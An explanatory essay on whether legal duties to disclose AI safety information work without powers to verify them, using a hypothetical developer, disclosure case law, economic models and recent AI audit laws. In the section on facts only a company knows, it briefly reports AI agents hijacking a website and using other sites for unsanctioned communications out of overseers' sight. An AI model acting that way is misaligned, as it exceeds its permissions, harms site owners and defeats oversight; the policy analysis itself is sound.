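# Do transparency duties need powers to verify what is disclosed?

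## What transparency duties require and how a disclosure can be wrong

A transparency duty is a legal obligation to publish information or hand it over. Governments have placed such duties on public bodies, through freedom of information laws, and on companies, through the rules on published accounts. More recently, some have placed them on the developers of the most capable AI models. A transparency duty does not by itself give anyone the right to check what is disclosed. A verification power is legal authority to test a disclosure against evidence the discloser did not choose, by demanding documents, inspecting, running tests or requiring an audit. Supporters of transparency disagree about whether the duties work without such powers, partly because the duties differ a good deal and disclosures can be wrong in different ways.

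### Answering, publishing, reporting

Some transparency duties begin with a request for information. Under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone who makes a request to a public authority has the right to be told in writing whether it holds the information and, if it does, to receive it, according to *The right to recorded information and requests for documents* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for the Act. The requester chooses the subject, and the authority searches for the information. Newham Council's *Responding to your request* says that people who write to the London council can expect a reply within 20 working days unless it has a ground for refusal, such as a cost above £450.

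Other duties require disclosure on a schedule. Companies with shares on the US market file periodic reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Along with the figures, they must describe known trends likely to have a material effect on sales or income. This requirement comes from a rule called Item 303, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024, available on Justia). A system card, the report on test results, risk judgements and safeguards that an AI developer publishes with a model, is similar, but its date depends on the model's release.

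The remaining form of duty is the safety incident report, which notifies an authority that an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

Failure to comply is easier to see with some of these forms than with others. Everyone knows on the due date if a company files no annual report, and a person who writes to a council knows if it ignores the letter. But the developer usually decides whether an event counts as an incident, and when it files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether an incident went unreported or none occurred.

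### Four ways a disclosure fails

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases a model called Heron under a law that requires the company to publish the results of every safety test it ran. Larkfield states in Heron's system card that the model refused 392 of 400 requests (98%) for help in making a dangerous pathogen, and that outside experts tested the model before release.

The card may be false. Larkfield's own test logs show 312 refusals, which is 78%, and somebody at the company changed the number.

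Larkfield may instead omit something the duty covers. Suppose the company also tested whether Heron could break into computer networks, and Heron succeeded in 9 out of 20 attempts. If the card doesn't mention hacking, it is incomplete even if every sentence in it is true.

The Macquarie case shows that omissions are difficult for the law to deal with. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content near 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a cap of 0.5%, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that Item 303 had required the company to disclose the risk. According to Justia's summary, the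 Supreme Court held unanimously that the anti-fraud rule behind the lawsuit does not cover pure omissions, only those that make something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out what Item 303 requires, but investors cannot sue over a pure omission under this rule, so one fewer party has a reason to look for such omissions.

Larkfield's second sentence might be literally true and still mislead. The outside experts were two contractors who spent an afternoon testing an earlier version of Heron before its release. Most readers would picture far more thorough testing. Lawyers call this a half-truth. Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* repeats the Supreme Court's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, whereas not mentioning the cake at all is a pure omission.

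A ban on false statements need not cover half-truths. Patrick Daley Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, took three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the people collecting its debts that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan, and a jury convicted him under a federal law against false statements. Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges* reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court threw out the appeal ruling that had upheld the conviction. The justices sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statement was false. They read "false" to mean untrue, so the law does not cover statements that are misleading but true. One of the opinion's examples, discussed in the law firm Steptoe's *US Supreme Court Further Constricts Fraud Prosecutions With Thompson Decision*, is a surgeon who tells a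 patient that he has done a hundred of these operations, when ninety-nine of the patients died. Whether Larkfield's sentence about outside experts can break a disclosure law therefore depends on whether the legislature wrote "false" or "false or misleading".

Finally, the card may accurately copy a record that was wrong. Larkfield used a computer program to score Heron's replies, and the program counted any reply that opened with an apology as a refusal. In 80 cases Heron apologised and then helped anyway. The logs therefore showed 392 refusals when the true number was 312, and the staff copied 392 into the card without lying.

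Freedom of information law gives requesters a right to whatever the records contain, including errors. According to the ICO's *Finding and preparing the information*, an authority must normally release information it knows to be inaccurate, though it should normally explain the problem. The law can also be very strict about how faithfully records are reproduced. When the body that oversees British MPs' expenses gave a requester a typed transcript of some receipts, the Information Commissioner found that it had broken the Act because the transcript left out the logos, layout and handwritten comments. A tribunal agreed. The right to information can therefore cover a receipt's logos and layout without any assurance that the amount on it is correct.

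An AI developer with accurate records can still leave a risk out of its disclosures because nobody has thought to test for it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an expert report that California's governor commissioned, that developers can disclose only what they know, and that developers alone do not fully understand their models' risks.

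A reader with only the card could spot little of this. She would catch a false number if it clashed with another one, for instance if Larkfield had printed "392 of 400" next to "89%". She might notice an omission if the law lists the subjects a card must cover, or if the card for the previous Heron had a chapter on hacking, but she would not notice the absence of a test she had never heard of. She has the best chance of spotting the half-truth, because "outside experts" with no names, dates or hours attached should make her suspicious, though she still wouldn't know what actually happened. She could not detect the wrong record, because a 98% produced by a faulty program looks the same in print as one that somebody invented or one that is correct.

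### The checks, from weakest to strongest

Lawmakers can deal with this in several ways. The order below is rough, because a well-aimed demand for documents can reveal more than a narrow audit.

| Check | What it involves | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| False-statement liability | A penalty for disclosing something materially untrue or misleading | A lie that someone has already exposed |
| Certification | A named officer signs that the disclosure is accurate | Carelessness, and lies that the officer would uncover by asking staff before signing |
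| Duties to keep records | The discloser must preserve logs, drafts and data | Little directly, but an investigator can later compare the disclosure with the records |
| Document demands | An authority compels the discloser to hand over records | False figures that contradict the records, and omitted tests that left a paper trail |
| Inspection | Officials go and look at premises, systems or files | Records that nobody knew to ask for, and practices that differ from the written account |
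| Audit | An outside party examines the disclosure and its evidence, and states an opinion | Figures without support, misleading presentation, and some faulty records |
| Independent measurement | An outsider repeats the test or runs a new one | Wrong results, including honest ones |

Only document demands, inspection, audit and independent measurement involve verification powers, and only where the law backs them. An audit does not count if the discloser invites it and selects the evidence. Liability, certification and record-keeping change what happens to Larkfield once somebody has a reason to doubt the card, but they do not cause anyone to check it.

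The Heron card also shows why weaker checks remain useful when a stronger one is available. If the 98% was invented, an official who demands the logs will find out, because they show 312 refusals rather than 392. If the scoring program was at fault, the logs and the card will both show 392, and the official will see no error. Someone would have to read the replies or run the test again to find it. But an outsider who reruns the pathogen test learns nothing about the hacking test that Larkfield left out. A request for files is a better way to find that omission.

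Reports from insiders can supplement all of these. An engineer who was present at the hacking test can tell a regulator that it took place, roughly when, and where the results are. The regulator can then request a particular file instead of making a vague demand for "all safety records". She can also report things that were never recorded. She is much less able to help the regulator discover the faulty scoring program if she trusts it, as everyone else at Larkfield does.

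### When a lie pays

The case for any of these checks depends partly on how much lying they prevent, and economists have a simple framework for this. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the chance of catching an offender and the size of the punishment as public choices, with the chance depending on spending on police and courts. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory of enforcement by regulators, inspectors and tax auditors as well as police.

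For disclosures, let G be what the discloser gains by lying and F the penalty. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that someone finds out about a false or incomplete disclosure and proves it. Lying does not pay when

pF > G.

Suppose the invented 98% brings Larkfield an extra $2 million in profit, and the fine is $10 million. Then the lie loses money on average only if p exceeds 2/10, or 20%. If p is only 5%, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the lie leaves Larkfield $1.5 million better off on average. The government can raise the expected penalty to $2.5 million, more than the lie earns, either by raising p to 25% or by leaving p at 5% and raising the fine to $50 million.

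In the formula, multiplying the fine by five has the same effect as multiplying p by five. Raising the fine looks easier, since a legislature can do it with one amendment, while raising p takes staff, access and money. But Larkfield may not have $50 million to pay. A statute may also cap the fine, and if the cap is $1 million, Larkfield could be certain of detection and still come out $1 million ahead. The equivalence also holds only if the company cares only about averages. A cautious manager might fear a small chance of a ruinous fine more than a larger chance of a bearable one.

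p is the chance that someone discovers the lie multiplied by the chance of then proving it. If those chances are 25% and 20%, p is 5%. Insiders mostly raise the chance of discovery, while record-keeping duties mostly raise the chance of proof, which is why a company with something to hide would prefer not to have kept the logs.

p and F also vary with the kind of failure. Where a law punishes false statements but not silence, F for an omission is zero, and a cautious company will say less. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* predicts that liability for misleading statements about catastrophic risk will lead AI companies to avoid the subject. This is one person's guess about incentives rather than evidence, but the arithmetic supports it.

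A regulator will rarely know G, so the standard solution in the theory is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one violator in four, the fine should be $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm. This works better for pollution than for a safety report, where a wrong figure might do no harm or an enormous amount.

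The formula leaves out reputation, honest error and moral motives. If exposure would also cost Larkfield $40 million in lost customers, the original $10 million fine is enough even at a p of 5%, because the total loss is $50 million. But customers can only punish a lie they have heard about, so reputation adds to F and does not replace p. Nobody at Larkfield decided to accept the fault in the scoring program, so a penalty could not have deterred that mistake, though the prospect of one might have led the staff to test the program more carefully. Many people would also refuse to print a false safety figure however unlikely they were to be caught, and in a company run by such people, a check is mainly useful for finding mistakes.

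Some think that publication plus liability for false statements is enough, because rivals, journalists and investors will read what a company publishes, and a large enough penalty makes up for rare detection. The opposing view, which Bommasani and colleagues put as "trust but verify", is that outsiders often cannot rely on a disclosure unless someone independent can check it. Others think that candour and independent sources matter more than powers to check, since an official can only ask for what somebody was willing to write down.

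## The view that publication and liability for false statements are enough

People who hold this view expect readers to do the checking. Once Larkfield publishes that Heron refused 98% of requests for help with a pathogen, anyone who would gain from proving the company wrong has a specific claim to test. A rival developer can buy access to Heron, send it 400 similar requests and publish the count, which would catch even the honest mistake in the scoring program. An academic can do the same and publish an article about it. Journalists can ask why the counts differ, and investors who relied on the card can sue. Larkfield's own engineers can compare the public figure with the logs.

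None of these groups needs to be very good at detecting lies. Suppose each of the five has an independent 5% chance of catching an invented figure and proving it. The chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the detection probability is about 23%. In the earlier example, the lie earned Larkfield $2 million and the fine was $10 million, so lying became unprofitable on average once the detection probability passed 20%. In practice the chances are not independent, because journalists often hear about a lie from staff, so the true total would be lower. A legislature could make up some of the difference with a bigger fine.

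Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed a law along these lines in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage severe risks, and certify that they were following it. They would also have to publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. The proposal's core tenets did not include an outside audit.

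Anthropic presented the ban on lying as a protection for whistleblowers. A developer that ignores its own safety policy may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may not qualify for whistleblower protection. If lying about compliance is illegal, an employee who exposes the lie is reporting a violation, and the existing protections apply. Besides adding a penalty, the ban therefore makes staff more willing to speak up, which raises the chance of detection. Anthropic added that the ban would focus enforcement on companies that had deliberately misbehaved.

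The other half of the case is that inspectors need a standard to inspect against. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models go out of date within months. Suppose a statute had fixed the 400 pathogen questions as the official test. A year later, every model might pass and the main danger might be hacking, but Larkfield would still be paying people to ask the 400 questions. Under a duty to publish, the company can change its tests as the risks change, and readers can complain if it chooses bad ones.

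Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained this reasoning more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but much less clear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then, he argues, could have produced pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. In his view, disclosure would let the public and scientists see the risks as they emerged, and legislators could use that evidence to write narrower rules later. This argument supports disclosure as a sensible first stage, but it does not imply that audits would never be worth having.

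Anthropic also wrote, in a March 2025 response to a draft of the California expert report, that transparency, done thoughtfully, costs little and can lead companies to compete in ways that leave everyone better off.

### What silence gives away

Economists have formalised the argument from competition in a result called unravelling. They usually cite two 1981 papers for it, Sanford Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good news and bad news*. If firms can stay silent but cannot lie, competition for readers' good opinion can push nearly all of them to disclose, even when no law requires it.

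Take four developers whose models score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test. Readers know these four scores but not which developer has which, so at first they assume that a silent developer is average:

(90 + 70 + 50 + 30) / 4 = 60.

The developers with scores of 90 and 70 look better if they publish, so they do. Readers can then work out that the two silent developers have 50 and 30, and they assume an average of 40 for each. The developer with 50 was happy to be taken for a 60 but does not want to be taken for a 40, so it publishes too. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and readers know its score even though it has not published.

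If this works, it helps with omissions, which a ban on false statements does not cover. Larkfield left the hacking test out of Heron's card. If every rival's card has a chapter on hacking, readers should assume that Larkfield's result was bad, so Larkfield would do better to publish any result except the worst possible one. The legislature would not have to list every test in the statute.

The unravelling result depends on the assumption that firms cannot lie. If the developer with 30 can print "90" without penalty, so can everyone else. Readers then learn nothing from a 90 and go back to assuming 60. Liability for false statements is supposed to deter lying, but it does so only if the penalty and the probability of detection are high enough. Unravelling shows what readers could learn from silence if lying were already prevented. It can't show that checks are unnecessary, because it assumes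 the honesty that checks are meant to secure.

Publishing must also do the developer little harm. Suppose it sets a developer back the equivalent of 15 points, perhaps because a detailed card helps rivals. The developer with 90 still publishes, since 75 beats 60. The other three average 50, so the developer with 70 publishes as well, since 55 beats 50. The process stops there, because the developer with 50 would be left with 35 after publishing and gets 40 by staying silent. Some developers may also be silent because they never ran the test, so a developer with a bad score can pass for one of them by not publishing.

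Readers also have to be suspicious enough when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple two-player laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it. The receiver then had to act on the disclosure or its absence. The researchers also asked players what they believed, to compare their beliefs with their choices.

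Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. But receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many of them were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Jin and colleagues found this among players who did not get repeated feedback, so people who regularly learn what was withheld may do better. Readers of system cards seldom learn that, but one suspicious researcher with a large audience can tell thousands of less suspicious readers what a missing chapter probably means.

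Trusting readers can give the two lowest-scoring of the four developers a reason to stay silent. Suppose three quarters of readers always assume that a silent developer scores 60, while the rest reason correctly. After the top two have published, the readers who reason correctly estimate that a silent developer scores 40, so the average estimate is (0.75 × 60) + (0.25 × 40) = 55. The developer that scores 50 now does better by staying silent, and so does the developer that scores 30, which is overrated by 25 points.

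A summary of the research on VoxEU, an economics site, ends by advising policymakers to help customers understand what silence means. A disclosure law could do some of this by requiring developers to write "not tested" or "withheld" beside each listed risk. But those entries would also be the developer's own statements, and someone would need a way to tell if they were false.

### How the developers changed their minds

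California enacted something close to this view. Its first attempt at a law on the most capable models, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The expert report he then commissioned, by Bommasani and colleagues, listed third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection beside public reporting as the key instruments. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law that Newsom signed in September 2025 kept the reporting and the whistleblower protection but dropped the audits. It also capped penalties at $1 million per violation. That is half of what Larkfield earned from the invented 98%, so a supporter of this view should want a higher cap.

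Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Amodei writes that in early 2026 the company supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that went considerably further. *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026) reports that the bill combined publication duties like those California and New York already had with annual independent audits, which no American AI law had required before.

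In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for national legislation that includes the sentence "Self-assessment is not enough." Developers would still certify their own compliance each year, but they would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's main claims. The 2025 proposal banned only lies about compliance with the safety framework. The new one bans statements that are intentionally false or materially misleading, including those in the required tests and disclosures. The older wording might not have covered Larkfield's sentence about "outside experts", but the newer wording probably would.

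OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went further in April 2026 by backing another Illinois bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would shield developers from liability even if their AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage to property. Anthropic opposed the bill, and the company's head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". A state could remove liability for harm while keeping liability for false statements. But lawsuits over harm are one way in which a company's internal records come out, so such a shield would also make lies harder to discover.

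In a statement on state and federal laws, OpenAI now names "independent, objective audits" among the core elements that states should agree on, and praises Illinois for requiring independent verification of key disclosures. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, two of which set up a system for independent assessments and audits of AI. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that it had previously declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, from the news agency AFP, reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

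Amodei's explanation is similar. He writes that the risks "are clearly here", and that developers of frontier models should now face testing and audits comparable to those for aircraft. Both companies give the models' increased danger as their reason, and neither explanation relies on having caught a developer in a false disclosure. Increased danger is a good reason to want checks, because when a wrong safety report could lead to many deaths, a detection probability that was tolerable for a chatbot may be far too low. But it barely affects the original argument about incentives, which someone who thinks the companies exaggerate the danger could still accept.

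There are also commercial reasons to be wary of the new position. AFP reports that critics close to the White House think the companies want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. This complaint applies more to audits than to publication, because a company that has already run its tests can write them up fairly cheaply, while an outside audit is a new expense. The companies' answer is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's framework covers only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, and OpenAI wants national rules to apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. However, these critics are suspicious of mandatory rules in general, and in the AFP report they do not argue that publication and a ban on lying would be enough.

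Some laws still reflect parts of the older view. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois does require an audit under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, but the law sets no technical standard. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors there will check whether companies comply with the standards they set for themselves. Illinois thus accepted Anthropic's 2025 argument against fixed government standards without giving up on verification, and other legislatures worried about outdated tests could do the same.

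### Facts that only the company knows

The main objection to relying on readers is that they can challenge only what they can see. A rival can rerun the pathogen test because Heron is on sale, but it can't rerun a test on an earlier version that Larkfield never released. It also can't find out whether the staff finished the tests before the launch or whether a manager overruled them. Many of the commitments in a safety framework concern internal events like these.

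If rivals, academics, journalists and investors have no independent way to check such a claim, their 5% chances of detecting a lie in the earlier calculation fall to zero, leaving only the staff to expose it. The probability of detection is then 5%, so the $10 million fine no longer deters the lie, and a legislature relying on the fine alone would have to set it above $40 million.

Journalists can sometimes expose what a company leaves out without having verification powers, as they did with OpenAI's conduct in 2026. The Business Times reports that some of OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Reuters also found that agents had used more than ten other websites for unsanctioned communications, and OpenAI had not previously disclosed these sites. Readers of the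 company's earlier account had no way to notice the omission. Whether a law required OpenAI to disclose any of this is a separate question.

Defenders of the view can reply that when a company keeps a fact private, rarely does only one person there know it. The engineer who ran Larkfield's test knows that somebody changed the number, and so does everyone who has read her log. The ban on lying gives them something illegal to report, and certification gives an officer a reason to ask them before signing. In the example, staff alone would deter the lie if their chance of exposing it rose from 5% to more than 20%. That seems plausible if thirty people know the real figure and the law protects them, but much less so if only two know, or if those who know own shares that a scandal would make worthless. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. This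 would bring in more investors with a reason to look for false statements, but it could also give employees with shares more to lose by exposing one.

The reply also works only for lies. If the faulty scoring program had produced a wrong result for a version of Heron that Larkfield never released, no outsider could have repeated the test, and no employee would have known there was anything to report.

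## The view that disclosures cannot be relied on unless someone can check them

Larkfield runs the tests, keeps the logs and earns more if the results look good. It also decides what to leave out of Heron's system card. People who want verification powers think this makes the card weak evidence, because even a large fine for lying does little to deter it if nobody outside the company can detect a lie.

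### What a reader can learn from claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it, true or false, does not in itself make the speaker worse off and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such statements can carry. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses a message. The receiver, who knows what the sender wants and allows for it, then takes an action that affects them both.

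Suppose Heron's true safety is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only Larkfield knows it. A hospital deciding how much to rely on Heron wants its estimate to be exactly right. Larkfield wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the hospital believed exact figures, Larkfield would report 60 when the truth was 50. The hospital would expect this and subtract 10, so Larkfield would add 20, and so on. The hospital therefore can't believe exact figures from Larkfield.

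Vague statements can be relied on even if no one can check them. Suppose Larkfield calls Heron "poor" if its score is below 30 and "good" if it is above. The hospital then estimates 15 when it hears "poor" and 65 when it hears "good", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the score is exactly 30, Larkfield would like the hospital to estimate 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which word it uses. If the score is lower, Larkfield prefers an estimate of 15 because 65 would exaggerate the score more than it wants. So it tells the truth, but the hospital learns very little.

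How many such categories are possible depends on how far the two sides' interests differ. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, gives the rule for this case. If b is the number of points by which the sender wants the estimate inflated, the boundaries between categories must satisfy

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b.

With b = 10, there are two categories, with boundaries at 0, 30 and 100. With b = 2, there can be five, with boundaries at 0, 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100. Once b reaches 25, there can be only one category, and the hospital will keep its estimate of 50 whatever Larkfield tells it. A company that wants the sale regardless of how safe its model is would be in this position.

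Some claims are useful even if no one can check them. Wolitzky also describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products and so has no reason to lie about which one suits the buyer better. Larkfield might likewise give honest advice about which of its two models is safer while exaggerating the safety of both.

A disclosure law with penalties does make lying costly. The unravelling argument in the previous section assumed that firms could withhold information but not lie, whereas cheap talk assumes they can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two extremes of a continuum. Larkfield's position on that continuum depends mostly on the expected penalty, pF. If nobody can check the card, p is close to zero, and even a very large F leaves the card close to cheap talk. Many companies employ people who would not lie anyway, but the hospital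 can't tell which companies those are.

A second informed speaker can help. In one case Wolitzky covers, two senders both know the truth, and the receiver can punish both if their accounts differ. Each then has a reason to be honest if it expects the other to be. He warns that assuming the receiver can punish them this way may be unrealistic. A rival can't be the second sender for facts inside Larkfield, because it doesn't know them, but an auditor with access to the logs could.

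### Checking a few reports to keep the rest honest

Not every disclosure needs to be checked. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows its own profit and an investor who can learn it only through a costly audit. He first assumed that the firm's report determines with certainty whether an audit takes place. The best contract then resembles an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it says it can't pay.

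He then showed that random checks can be cheaper. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 in a good year and $40,000 in a bad one, and has promised the investor $50,000 after a good year and $20,000 after a bad one. If it pretends that a good year was bad, it keeps $80,000 instead of $50,000. But if an audit exposes the lie, it loses everything. Let q be the share of bad-year reports that the investor audits. Lying does not pay when

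80,000 × (1 − q) < 50,000,

which means that q must be above 37.5%. The investor can therefore leave about five in eight bad-year reports unchecked. It never needs to audit a good-year report, because no firm gains by pretending to owe more. A regulator with a small budget could use the same reasoning to concentrate on system cards that report low risk.

Townsend noted that tax audits and the timing of bank audits are partly random. He also considered punishments with no limit on their severity. With such punishments, the chance of a check could fall almost to zero, but some chance would have to remain for the punishment to discourage cheating. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two views is about how far penalties can replace checks.

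In Townsend's model an audit always reveals the truth. Real auditors miss things. Suppose auditors examine 1 report in 10 and catch 60% of the misstatements in the reports they examine. Then

p = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06,

and the penalty must exceed G/0.06, or about 17 times the gain. For the $2 million that Larkfield earned from its invented 98%, the fine would have to be more than $33 million. If the staff separately have a 5% chance of exposing the lie, p rises to 1 − (0.94 × 0.95), or 10.7%, and a fine of about $19 million is enough. Worse audits raise the figure quickly. If auditors caught only 10% of misstatements, p without the staff would be 1% and the fine would have to exceed $200 million.

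There are only a handful of frontier developers, so it is better to check a few claims in every developer's report than to audit one developer in ten. An auditor could pick 40 of Heron's 400 replies at random and read them. Since the faulty scoring program misjudged 80 of the 400, she should expect to find about eight in which Heron apologised and then helped. But Larkfield must not know in advance which claims she will pick, or it could be careful only with those.

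To find the hacking test that the card omits, the auditor has to start from records that Larkfield didn't write for her, such as its computer logs from that month.

### The case for auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the most detailed argument for applying this view to AI. They want independent experts to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to judge their practices, using information the public can't see. They reject companies "grading their own homework" partly because a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release is also competing to release it, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the tests or approve the model early. They also think a sincere developer can misjudge its own model, because colleagues who share the same assumptions tend not to question them. Their examples include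 the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they blame partly on regulators leaving too much certification to the manufacturer.

They also point out that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outsiders notice problems that companies miss, but weaker evidence about whether companies lie, since the developers that invite testers in are probably not those with the most to hide.

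Supporters of this view argue that publishing more would not remove the need for auditors, because some evidence should stay secret. A full account of how testers got past Heron's safeguards on pathogens would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Larkfield would have to leave it out even if it were completely candid, and readers could not tell whether it had done so for safety or to protect itself. An auditor could read the full account and tell the public whether the published summary was fair.

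Brundage and colleagues ask for much more access than a user of the product has. Auditors would test the model with its safeguards on and off. For some questions they would examine or modify its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. They would also see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions, and they would interview staff. Much of this concerns the company rather than the model. For example, an auditor might learn from meeting minutes that a manager had overruled the safety team, which she might never learn from questioning Heron. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

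Buyers, insurers, investors and governments would use the audit results. A hospital could rely on a shared assessment instead of paying for its own, and an insurer could charge less to cover a model with a good report. Careful developers should gain too, because at present a careless rival can make the same safety claims without paying for the work behind them, and customers can't tell the two apart. These groups don't all need the same audit, though. A hospital may be satisfied with a reasonable check for mistakes, while two governments that distrust each other would want proof that nobody had hidden a training run.

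The audits that are feasible now would not provide such proof. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend as the starting point for frontier AI, accepts much of what the company says without checking it and can't detect deliberate concealment. The 60% catch rate in the earlier example is therefore probably far too high for a well-planned lie. For now, the case for audits is stronger for catching mistakes and sloppy practice than for catching fraud.

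Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made this argument about California's SB 53 in a November 2025 briefing against using the law as a federal model. SB 53 requires companies to keep their published commitments, but ARI argued that the state has no systematic way to find out whether they do. ARI said the state would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and would probably act only in fairly egregious cases. A later section examines what the law allows officials to check.

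In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That breach had been public knowledge since the summer, so the suit is weak evidence of whether California would discover a false statement that nobody had noticed.

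ARI also argued that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks. An auditor would confirm that such a company's disclosure was accurate, so verification alone does not make AI safe. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, makes a similar point in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), arguing that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless other tools back them up. These arguments are a reason to have safety standards as well as audits, but they do not weaken the claim that unchecked disclosures are unreliable.

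Some developers have started to give auditors access. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to unfinished versions of its models, source code, training data and its own researchers. This is much of what *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for. Three of the four employ contributors to that paper, so some of the people arguing for audits stand to be paid for them. The access depends on agreements with OpenAI, which also cites its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. It is not a verification power, because a company that didn't want to be examined could refuse to sign. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that OpenAI supports, would embed outside evaluators in the leading developers. However, Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the new rules, that the federal proposals for mandatory audits have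 not yet become law.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access several million dollars a year. In response to complaints about cost, they propose deeper audits only where a mistake would be more serious, and they expect automation to lower some of the costs. The fees are small for the companies in question, since $1 million is 0.2% of the annual AI revenue at which Anthropic's proposed rules would start to apply.

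Delay may matter more than fees, since a rival could release two models while auditors spend months on one. The proponents would therefore review what changes slowly, such as a company's decision-making process, once or twice a year, and use shorter reviews for new releases. They also argue that audits need to cover the whole industry, because otherwise careful companies would pay for them and fall behind careless ones. This supports a legal duty, although the paper does not settle on a particular statute.

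Companies also worry about trade secrets. An auditor who knows how Larkfield trained Heron could be useful to its competitors. Proponents answer that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. Auditors can work on the company's premises, sign non-disclosure agreements and publish only a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator see the full report. These measures seem adequate for protecting documents, but it is harder to stop auditors from learning from what they see. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors with several clients will spread good practices among them, and Larkfield may reasonably worry that those practices will include its own methods.

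The security objection concerns theft rather than competition. Anyone who steals Heron's weights can run the model without safeguards, and every extra person or laptop with access gives a thief another way in. The proposed remedies include locked-down test environments, company-issued devices, and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets each side protect its material during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. These remedies are therefore least proven for audits that need the deepest access. Many checks don't need the weights, though, and an auditor could expose the invented 98% figure by reading a log in Larkfield's office. She might also find weaknesses in the company's own security, which would be useful, since at least two frontier developers have already had research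 secrets stolen.

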